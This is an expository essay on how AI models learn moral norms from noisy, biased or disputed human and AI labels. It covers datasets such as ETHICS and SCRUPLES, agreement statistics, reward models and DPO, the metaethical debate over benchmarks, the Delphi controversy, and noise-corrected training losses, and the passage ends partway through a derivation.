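# Learning moral norms from unreliable moral labels

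## What moral labels are and how a model learns from them

A moral label is a recorded judgement that an act is right or wrong, that one option is morally better than another, or that a text expresses a moral value. The labeller may be a person or an AI model. AI developers collect moral labels in large numbers and train models to reproduce them, so that a system learns what people count as right or wrong from examples instead of hand-written rules. Many of these labels are careless, biased, out of date or disputed. Usually there is also no ground truth to check them against, meaning no answer key established independently of the labels. A recurring research question is therefore how much a learner can recover from unreliable labels alone, and how much it can recover only with information from outside them.

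On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe something they did, and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. In one post, a smoker outside a convenience store saw a man in a wheelchair going from one smoker to the next, apparently asking for cigarettes. When the man turned towards him, the smoker walked down a flight of stairs. Four voters thought this was wrong and seven did not. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 such posts with 626,714 votes and labelled each post with the verdict that got the most votes. In the two-way version of these labels, the smoker's post is labelled "right".

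A model trained on that label gets no information about the four dissenting votes. The conversion also changed what the seven had written. They used the forum's shorthand for "not the asshole", which the dataset puts in a class meaning that the other person is in the wrong. The forum has a separate verdict for cases where nobody is in the wrong, but some of the seven may have meant only that the smoker did nothing bad.

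### The main forms of moral label

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets and distinguishes the scenario, which describes a case, from the label, which judges it. The simplest label is a right/wrong verdict. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 items. It includes thousands of these verdicts, such as "wrong" for talking loudly in a crowded movie theater and "not wrong" for bringing a passport onto a plane. Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded those with low agreement. The longer scenarios are Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. The staircase post, with eleven votes and a 64% majority, would have failed both tests. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese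 counterpart, also leaves out items on which evaluations split.

Such filters make the remaining labels more reliable, but they also remove the cases on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 contentious posts to test whether models trained on the clear cases would be less certain about the disputed ones. Given one clear post and one contentious post, the best of three models identified the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

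Other labels describe the moral content of a text without judging anyone. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) had 13 trained students tag 35,108 tweets with the categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. One tweet states that Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody set off protests in Baltimore, was unarmed and needed spinal surgery after the police beat him. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) reports that "harm", "cheating", "betrayal" and "non-moral" each got two labellers' votes for this tweet, and "authority" and "subversion" got one each.

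Labels can also record a choice between two options. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people which of two fictional patients should get a single kidney. One patient might be 30 years old, take one alcoholic drink a month and have no other major health problems, while the other might be 70, take five drinks a day and have skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that this format is popular for moral questions. However, a forced choice only ranks the two options. In a pair from Lourie and colleagues, all five labellers found it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.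 Their choices don't show whether they thought either act was wrong.

Chatbot developers use the same format. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Suppose a user wants a message telling his boss that he is ill when he is not. One response contains the lie, the other an honest request for a day off, and the labeller picks one. The choice mixes moral judgement with other judgements, since the labeller may also be rewarding style or obedience to the request.

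These datasets are less independent than their number suggests. Clausen and colleagues traced the vast majority back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, all built mainly on Reddit posts and crowdsourced work. A flaw in one of these three can therefore carry over to the datasets derived from it.

### Majority votes and agreement statistics

Suppose a team has 1,000 short scenarios and asks five people to label each one "wrong" or "acceptable", which makes 5,000 labels. Training usually requires one label per scenario, so teams commonly take a majority vote.

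How well the vote works depends on how the labellers err. Call whatever the labels are supposed to report the target (whether moral questions have a correct answer for it to consist in is a separate dispute). Say that each labeller has a flip rate of 10%, meaning a one-in-ten chance of recording the opposite of the target. If the five err independently, at least three must slip on the same scenario to spoil the vote. The probability of that is

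$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about nine scenarios in the 1,000. With a flip rate of 30% the figure rises to about 163. Now let all five go wrong together on the same 100 scenarios. Each labeller still errs 10% of the time, but the vote corrects none of it.

Teams also differ on what counts as a majority. Hoover and colleagues recorded a tag as present when at least half of a tweet's labellers chose it, so ties counted as yes. In the tweets about the 2016 US election, ties made up 61% of the majority labels that came from an even number of labellers. Mokhberian and colleagues kept only the most popular tag and broke ties at random. If four people labelled the Freddie Gray tweet, the first rule gives it four tags, including "non-moral", and the second gives it one of those four, chosen at random.

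Agreement statistics measure how often labellers match. Imagine that the five are unanimous on 600 of the 1,000 scenarios, split four to one on 250 and three to two on 150. Five people form ten pairs. A four-to-one split leaves six matching pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so the observed agreement is $0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.81$. Some of that would arise by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

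$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect if someone dealt out the same labels at random. Krippendorff's alpha makes much the same correction in terms of disagreement, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, and can also handle missing labels and graded scales. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If half of the 5,000 labels are "wrong", kappa and alpha both come to 0.62. If only 15% are, chance agreement climbs to 0.745 and both fall to about 0.25, although the labellers matched exactly as often as before.

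The effect is large in real data. In the hate-speech portion of the Twitter corpus, only 11 of 4,961 tweets have "care" as their majority tag. Kappa for that tag is 0.10, but a version of kappa that adjusts for rare labels gives 0.97.

Neither statistic measures correctness. Five labellers who share a prejudice can reach an alpha of 1, while five careful labellers split between two settled moral views will score low. Aiming for high agreement can also suppress real variation. Hoover and colleagues feared this, so they told their labellers to avoid rules of thumb that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement.

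### From labels to a trained model

A classifier learns from verdicts directly. It reads a scenario and outputs a probability $q$ that the label is "wrong". Training compares $q$ with the recorded label $y$ (1 for "wrong", 0 for "acceptable") using the cross-entropy loss,

$$-y \log q - (1-y)\log(1-q),$$

which is large when the model put high probability on the other answer. The training procedure then shifts the model's internal weights a little to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset. In the ideal case $q$ settles at the share of "wrong" labels among scenarios that the model treats as alike. The target appears nowhere in the formula. If labellers call an act "acceptable" by mistake, the loss rewards the model for predicting the mistake.

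Labels also only partly determine which features of a scenario the model relies on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier that gave one scenario a 55% chance of being clearly wrong, and 46% after they changed a character's name from Lauren to Ruth.

A model can be trained on the share of votes each verdict received instead of on the majority verdict alone. For the staircase post, the training target is then seven elevenths for one verdict and four elevenths for the other. Lourie and colleagues trained the same language model both ways, and using vote shares lowered its cross-entropy against the actual votes from 1.043 to 1.027. That gain is small compared with the gap to 0.735, their estimate for an ideal predictor that knew how the community divides on each post. They attributed much of the remaining difficulty to the complexity of the stories.

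Comparisons need a further step, because a choice between two patients attaches no value to either. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It gives each option $i$ a positive score $p_i$ and sets the probability that people choose $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the scoring method with three patients and 100 people judging each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the best fit gives b 0.57 and c 0.40. Those scores predict 64, 71 and 59 wins, which differ slightly from the counts because two adjustable scores cannot match three counts exactly. Only the ratios between scores have meaning, and they describe how predictable a choice is. In the real survey, the top profile scored more than four times as high as the runner-up, but Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding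 that saving a patient with that profile is four times as important.

A table of scores works for eight patient profiles but not for all the text a chatbot can produce, so a reward model, which is a neural network, computes the score from the text. If $p = e^{r}$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$ over all the preference pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues used this loss to train a model of how pleasant a situation is. The model ordered many situations sensibly, but it scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. In chatbot training, reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*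 (2025) points out that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the result.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward $r$, the chatbot that best balances reward against drift is known in closed form: it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response is compared with another. The loss for a pair with better response $y_w$ and worse response $y_l$ is then

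$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes the chatbot $\pi$ more likely, relative to where it started, to give the response labelled as better. A flipped label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ and pushes the chatbot the other way. DPO removes a stage of training but depends on the labels as much as before. It also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that one set of scores can represent everyone who labelled the responses.

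### Labels from written principles and from models

Language models now often label preference pairs in place of people. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document on how they should behave that lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on Claude's behaviour and uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations, responses in line with the stated values and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also describes experiments in training on documents that language models wrote, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is. When Claude ranks responses by consulting the constitution, the ranking is a moral label. People still shape that label through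 the text they wrote and the data used to train the model that reads it. A model does not tire after a thousand pairs, as a person might, but if it misreads a principle, it may make the same mistake in every pair where the principle applies.

### Five ways the labels can fail

Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the target. In the example's 5,000 labels, it could come from random slips, unreliable labellers, disagreement between perspectives, shared bias or change over time. A single scenario can show how differently these work. A man reads his partner's messages while she sleeps. Three labellers call this "wrong" and two call it "acceptable".

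Perhaps one of the two meant "wrong" and pressed "acceptable" by mistake. This is a random slip, which anyone could make on any scenario. Or one of them may be clicking "acceptable" every time to finish sooner. That is a problem with the person's labeller reliability, and it will affect their answers to the other 999 scenarios too. Labeller reliability means how often, and in what pattern, a person's answers match the target.

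The two may also have thought about it and believe that partners owe each other no such privacy. This is perspective disagreement, a stable difference that comes from a moral view or a way of reading the case. Outvoting these two removes a position that some people hold. For instance, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reports that participants' preferences varied greatly, but Freedman and colleagues' method pooled all their answers into one set of scores. It is hard to tell a different view from a mistake. When ten labellers in India judged each of the short ETHICS scenarios again, their majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings, and only some from cultural differences.

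Labellers who share a bias may not disagree at all. If all five come from a circle where reading a partner's phone is normal, all five will label the scenario "acceptable", whatever the target is. Narrow pools of labellers are common. Ten of the 13 students who labelled the Twitter corpus placed themselves on the liberal side, and Hoover and colleagues thought it likely that ideology could affect how people tag political tweets.

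Labels can also become outdated, since a verdict from 2018 may record a view that the community has since given up. One person may also answer the same question differently on different days, which is called response instability. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested for response instability by giving the same people the same kidney comparisons in several sessions. The 1,000-scenario dataset could not reveal it because each labeller answers each scenario only once.

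## What a moral label could be wrong about

Label noise is error relative to a target, so nobody can say how noisy a set of moral labels is without first specifying what the labels should represent. There are at least four candidate targets, and the label "eating meat is acceptable" can be correct under one and mistaken under another.

| Target | The label is correct if | "Eating meat is acceptable" is mistaken if |
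|---|---|---|
| A moral fact | the act has that moral status, whatever anyone thinks | the harm to animals makes eating meat wrong, even if everyone alive approves |
| The norms of a named community | most members of the community, at a stated time, judge the act that way | the community forbids meat, as observant Jains do |
| The labeller's own settled view | the labeller would stand by the answer after thinking it over | the labeller objects to meat and clicked "acceptable" out of habit |
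| The result of a fair procedure | a fair procedure, specified in advance, yields that answer | a citizens' panel hears the evidence and votes against meat |

An American labeller who gave up meat on moral grounds last year might still label eating meat "acceptable" out of habit. Most American adults see nothing wrong with eating meat, but a panel of 100 randomly chosen citizens might vote 60 to 40 that it is wrong after hearing from farmers, vets and philosophers. Her label would then match the norms of American adults, but not her own view or the panel's verdict. These comparisons don't settle whether the label matches a moral fact.

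The choice of target also limits what cleaning a dataset can achieve. Suppose two targets, A and B, require different answers on a share $d$ of the scenarios. On each of those scenarios a two-way label matches exactly one of them. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of labels that are mistaken under each target, then

$$e_A + e_B \geq d.$$

If American norms and the panel's results differ on 80 of 1,000 scenarios, labels that follow American norms perfectly contain 80 mistakes by the panel's standard. Changing those labels to match the panel would create 80 mistakes by the American standard.

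Some datasets define what makes a label correct. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to judge as a typical person from the United States would. Under that instruction, a vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong should still label it "acceptable", and that label would be correct.

### The argument that there is no ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric for scoring a model on it. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should spare passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, more people or fewer. They argue against using the answers as a benchmark, which would mean scoring a car's software by how closely its choices match the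 average answer.

1. A benchmark measures how well a system does something only if there is a ground truth to compare its outputs with.
2. For ethics, that ground truth would have to consist of facts about what is right, independent of what people think or prefer.
3. Survey answers record what people think. They can stand in for moral facts only if such facts exist and people have some access to them.
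4. Philosophers dispute whether such facts exist, so AI researchers may not assume it.
5. A high score therefore does not entitle anyone to call a system ethical, and if there are no moral facts, no score could.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that a benchmark is impossible. If benchmarking requires moral facts, and nobody knows whether there are any, then nobody knows whether benchmarking is possible. LaCroix and Luccioni's wording moved toward the weaker claim. In the 2022 draft, they introduce their discussion of metaethics, the study of what morality is, as showing why benchmarking is impossible. In the version published in 2025, they introduce it as showing that researchers take contested claims for granted, although the word "impossible" remains in the abstract.

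LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that benchmarking would fail even if there were moral facts, because the world contains endlessly many situations and training data cannot cover them all. But the same is true of recognising road signs. A finite test never guarantees good behaviour everywhere, but it can still measure behaviour on the cases it contains. They add that a blunder in a moral situation is worse than a lost game of chess. Those higher stakes are a reason to rely less on the score, whatever it measures.

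A benchmark needs a ground truth to measure accuracy, but some tests don't need one. For example, a tester can check whether a model gives the same verdict on two wordings of the same case without knowing which verdict is right.

Philosophers' disagreement about morality does not by itself show that there is no moral truth. Physicians disagreed for years about whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, though the question had a correct answer all along. Many moral disagreements also involve factual ones. For example, two people who disagree about eating fish may disagree about whether fish feel pain. Cases are harder when people agree on all such facts and still differ. The ulcer researchers at least agreed on what evidence would settle their question, but there is no accepted test for whether eating fish is wrong. An anti-realist takes this as evidence that there are no moral facts, while a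 realist can reply that moral facts exist but are hard to know. Either way, someone checking moral labels has no answer key, so LaCroix and Luccioni's argument keeps most of its practical force even if moral facts exist.

The easiest premise to reject is that a label can be accurate only about opinion-independent facts, because a label can also be right or wrong about a community's norms. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a version of this objection, which is that a vision model can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that the pictures exist and people agree on what counts as a unicorn, so the labels can be accurate. Without moral facts, they say, data could be accurate only about conventions, preferences or values, which are not what researchers mean by "ethics". They allow that someone could perhaps benchmark social conventions.

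This is a large concession, because it still allows benchmarks of what a particular community thinks. A developer who wants to know what American adults think of eating meat can ask a representative sample of them. Only the description of the score has to change, from "92% ethical" to "agrees with this group's verdicts 92% of the time". LaCroix and Luccioni recommend something similar, that researchers speak of values instead of ethics, because they would then have to say which values and whose. But a benchmark that measures agreement with a community can't detect faults in that community's norms.

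### The dispute over Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short verdict. "Helping a friend" was good, and "helping a friend spread fake news" was bad. The developers had trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced judgements they compiled from earlier datasets including ETHICS and Social-Chem-101. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily visitors obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The site added a disclaimer within days.

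Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made the fullest criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, which followed their first response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They call any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy", and their case does not rest on the embarrassing outputs.

One complaint is that Delphi's training data mixed moral judgements with judgements about health. For example, Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad. A deeper complaint is that Delphi prescribes, although its developers presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues argue that a system which issues verdicts on new cases is prescribing, because a moral verdict ranks some actions above others. In the terms used here, Delphi learned a community's norms but presented them as moral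 facts, because its outputs took the form "it's wrong" without mentioning who thinks so.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. At a historical contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses was very close to its true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no single verifiable answer. Averaging can also make a common prejudice count as the correct answer. Their example is hostility to Roma people, the majority view in some parts of Europe.

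Calling that majority mistaken requires a standard other than majority opinion. Talat and colleagues look for one in public debate. They argue that societies form their ethical views by contesting accepted norms, as they did with slavery, whereas a trained model preserves the opinions of one moment and gives people no way to contest them. This standard is closest to the fair-procedure target, except that the procedure never ends.

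The developers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, replied in a revised preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2022). They appeal to a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which is to collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for the patterns they share. They argue that the method is useful whichever theory of morality is true. If there are objective moral truths, refining common-sense judgements may lead to them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. If morality is a human construct, the method still gives a broadly representative picture of what people believe.

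The claim about human constructs is sound if the sample is representative. The claim about objective truths depends on refining the pooled judgements, since pooling alone leaves shared errors in place. Rawls later added principles of justice to correct the pooled judgements, a method called reflective equilibrium. Delphi's developers acknowledge that Delphi alone does not make that correction.

The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes the narrower claim that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of US participants. Jiang and colleagues do not necessarily endorse those judgements, and they write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions with authority. Success now means matching crowdworkers' labels, which Delphi does on 92.8% of unseen examples. GPT-4 reached 79.5%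 without any worked examples in its prompt, and the older GPT-3 reached 82.8% with them. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture of judgements in their data by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. They answer the objection that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless by citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems.

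Outside evidence suggests that Delphi did learn the norms of a particular group. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that, with some inconsistencies, it tended to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups that labelled its data. Those labellers were mainly educated white Americans. Delphi answered that eating with the left hand in India is normal, although people there consider it unclean.

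The developers also tested Delphi against a standard from outside the labels. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with about 6% of those about groups such as the poor, the homeless and the rich. A disagreement could mean that Delphi predicted the labellers' judgments badly, or that it correctly predicted they would deny the right, in which case the error was in the judgments Delphi was meant to predict.

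Naming US participants as the target answers the objection that Delphi has no ground truth, but not the objection about how its predictions are used. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for machine-written stories, which turned predictions about American crowdworkers into a rule for another system. Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a purely descriptive system gives ethical outputs only if it happened to receive ethical inputs.

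### Asking whether a rule is broken

Even when the community and date are fixed, the wording of the question affects what a label means. When the Delphi team changed their statements to say that poor people *should* have the right to own property, disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. The original wording could also be read as a claim about how the world is.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, studied this kind of effect in a controlled experiment. They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 online workers label each item under each of two conditions.

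In the descriptive condition, workers did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers recorded a violation if a worker reported any of them. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. An item violates the code if it has any of the features, so the two methods should give the same result.

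The share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. It was usually higher in the descriptive condition. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of the individual forum comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals on which the descriptive labels were already divided, it was significant for 63%. Workers in the descriptive condition were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 features.

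Knowing more about the situation doesn't seem to explain why the workers who saw the code gave different labels. Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third group to judge the features after telling them the context, for example that the question was whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, and this group's labels still differed from the normative ones. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a false accusation may harm someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate.

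Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found violations where people had found none. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50% to 95% of it. For the forum comments, switching a small model from descriptive to normative labels raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on descriptive labels raised accuracy by only 2.1%.

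Whether this gap is an error depends on what the labels are meant to capture. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdict as arguably correct, because the systems they have in mind should reproduce human judgements of violation. They leave open whether people ought to judge the facts first and then apply the rule. Someone who wants the written code applied strictly could count the lenient verdicts as noise instead.

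The codes were invented, the workers came from a single platform, and breaking a pet code is not the same as acting wrongly. Still, some moral datasets convert labels in a similar way. For part of Delphi's training data, its developers took labels marking whether social media posts were offensive and turned them into verdicts on the act of posting. If the pattern carries over, such verdicts are harsher than the ones people would have given directly.

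### Reasonableness in place of correct verdicts

Another response is to stop looking for the correct verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the model's judgements with some ground truth, such as crowdworkers' labels or expert opinion. Only 10 assess whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds even if it differs from the reference answer.

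Snoswell and colleagues think that ground truth is unattainable in moral evaluation except in extreme cases. They start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that reasonable people can disagree on most moral questions of any complexity. Someone has to aggregate people's judgements to produce one answer key, but different methods give different keys, with no way to choose among them. The resulting key may also be inconsistent, even with only three labellers.

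| | Animal suffering matters morally | If it matters, eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | yes | yes | yes |
| Labeller B | yes | no | no |
| Labeller C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each labeller is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained on these three majority labels would therefore learn an inconsistent position that none of the labellers holds.

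Snoswell and colleagues propose holding a model to the standards people in a pluralistic society hold one another to, rather than to a single answer. The model should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. They argue that people can cooperate with such an agent because people can predict how it will respond to reasons. They found little work on most of these qualities, and none of the 69 papers examined whether a model's verdict actually depends on the reasons it gives.

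The proposal changes what counts as label noise. A label on scenario $x$ is mistaken only when it falls outside $R(x)$, the set of reasonable verdicts on $x$. For eating meat, $R(x)$ plausibly contains both "wrong" and "acceptable", so neither label needs correcting. For torturing a dog for fun, it contains only "wrong". A cleaning method that moves every minority label to the majority side would correct mistaken labels about torturing the dog, but it would also remove reasonable verdicts about eating meat.

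However, the proposal still needs a standard, because someone has to draw the boundary of $R(x)$, and a verdict outside it is mistaken in the old sense. A boundary based on opinion in 1800 would have included the defence of slavery. Consistency is easier to test, but it also depends on a judgement about which cases are morally similar, and a model can apply a prejudice with perfect consistency. The proposal works best where people argue about hard cases but agree on the extremes, because otherwise someone must again decide what the target is.

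### Choosing a target without settling metaethics

For a moral realist, a moral label is a report about a fact, and labellers may be systematically wrong about it. A label isn't correct just because most people agree with it. This explains how a whole society could have been wrong about slavery, but it also means that no survey can show a developer which labels are correct.

A relativist holds that acts are right or wrong only relative to a community's standards, so "eating meat is acceptable" can be true in Texas and false in a Jain monastery. On this view, LaCroix and Luccioni are wrong to treat conventions as a mere proxy, because moral claims are about those conventions, and a good survey of them supplies the ground truth. A familiar objection is that relativism seems to make early opponents of slavery mistaken by definition. Relativists can reply that the reformers appealed to deeper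 standards their community already held.

Constructivists hold that moral truth is what people would agree to under fair conditions. They can therefore overrule a prejudiced majority without appealing to facts independent of all human judgement. Their conclusions depend on how they set up the procedure. Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Whether those principles allow eating meat may depend on whether the people choosing could turn out to be pigs.

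Some philosophers deny that moral claims can be true, either because such claims only express attitudes or because they all rest on a mistake. They can still treat a label as noisy when it misreports the attitude of the person who gave it, which leaves the labeller's settled view as a possible target for learning.

A developer does not have to choose among metaethical theories, and there is an argument against trying. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Wei Dai warns against building any contested metaethical theory into the design of AI systems. Dai gives the example of inferring that because moral realism is false, people cannot be wrong about their own values, and that an AI can therefore safely just empower them. If the theory is mistaken, a design based on it will be mistaken too. One participant in the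 discussion, who rejects realism, shared part of the worry, arguing that there are bad ways to reflect on one's values even if there is no single correct outcome. Another objected to calling morality unsolved and preferred "under-defined".

A developer can keep the choice of target visible and reversible. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that people who publish datasets disclose the exact question they put to labellers. Keeping every individual answer, with its date and some information about who gave it, lets others score the same data against a different community later. A developer can also ask labellers about a sample of scenarios in two ways, "is this wrong?" and "would most people in your country call this wrong?", and have a citizens' panel deliberate on the same sample. The choice between these targets affects a scenario's label only if the three sources disagree, and correcting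 the label then requires choosing which source to treat as right.

Some corrections to moral labels are safer than others because they improve the data under more views of what the labels should measure. A mis-click misreports what the labeller thinks, so removing it helps whenever people's views are evidence about what the labels should measure. Overruling a labeller who meant her label is riskier. It may make the data a better record of her community's norms but a worse record of her own view, and whether it brings the data closer to a moral fact depends on whether her label or its replacement is right.

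## Random error and how training can allow for it

Random error is label noise that has nothing to do with what a case is about, such as a mis-click that was just as likely on any other scenario. In the simplest model, every label has the same flip rate $e$:

$$P(\text{recorded label} \neq y \mid x, y) = e \quad \text{for every scenario } x \text{ and correct label } y.$$

Here $y$ is the label that matches the chosen target.

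A slightly more general model has two error rates, where $e_w$ is the chance that a labeller records "acceptable" when "wrong" is correct, and $e_a$ is the chance of the opposite mistake. Labellers who hesitate to accuse anyone might have $e_w = 0.4$ and $e_a = 0.1$. Each rate is still the same for every case it applies to, so these labellers would mark a murder "acceptable" as often as a rude remark. Neither model covers errors that are more common in particular kinds of case or that most labellers share.

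### Why random flips are the easiest errors to handle

Independent errors rarely coincide, so a majority vote removes most of them. If five labellers each err 20% of the time, the majority errs about 5.8% of the time. In a set of 1,000 scenarios, that is an average of 58 mistakes instead of a single labeller's 200. With eleven labellers, the majority's error rate falls to about 1.2%.

Extra labels cost money, but a model can get a similar benefit from one label per scenario, because it pools scenarios that it treats as alike. If "wrong" is correct for a share $\eta$ of such a group, the share recorded as "wrong" is

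$$\tilde\eta = (1-2e)\,\eta + e.$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $\tilde\eta$ is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is. With enough data, a model that predicts the more common recorded label therefore gives the right answer. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) flipped 40% of the labels in a standard two-class test problem. Without any correction for the flips, the accuracy of an ordinary support vector machine, a common type of classifier, fell only from 90.8% to 88.5%.

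Unequal error rates can change which label is more common. For the labellers who hesitate to accuse, $\tilde\eta = 0.5\eta + 0.1$, so a group in which 60% of the acts are wrong has only 40% recorded as "wrong". If half the acts were wrong, 35% would be recorded as "wrong", so the model should answer "wrong" whenever it predicts a recorded share above 35%. Natarajan and colleagues show that a developer can get the same effect during training by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently. In this example, the weights are 0.65 for a recorded "wrong" and 0.35 for a recorded "acceptable".

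Even a single flip rate distorts the probabilities. At $e = 0.2$, a true 90% becomes a recorded 74%. In preference pairs, the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds of the choice, so the gap for a 90% preference shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. Strong preferences lose a larger share of their gap than weak ones. A 99% preference loses about 71%, and a 60% preference loses about 40%. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it underestimates how much better the best ones are.

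### Deriving the corrected loss

Natarajan and colleagues look for a replacement loss that equals the ordinary loss on the correct label once the flips average out. Fix the model's prediction and write $L(y)$ for the ordinary loss when the label is $y$. The replacement $\tilde L$ has to satisfy one equation for each possible correct label:

$$(1-e)\,\tilde L(\text{wrong}) + e\,\tilde L(\text{acceptable}) = L(\text{wrong}),$$
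$$(1-e)\,\tilde L(\text{acceptable}) + e\,\tilde L(\text{wrong}) = L(\text{acceptable}).$$

Multiplying the top equation by $1-e$ and the bottom one by $e$, then subtracting, removes $\tilde L(\text{acceptable})$. The left side becomes $((1-e)^2 - e^2)\,\tilde L(\text{wrong})$, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$. The same steps work for the other label, so with $\bar y$ for the opposite of $y$,

$$\tilde L(y) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y) - e\,L(\bar y)}{1-2e}.$$

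With two rates, the corrected loss for a recorded "wrong" is

$$\tilde L(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-e_a)\,L(\text{wrong}) - e_w\,L(\text{acceptable})}{1-e_w-e_a},$$

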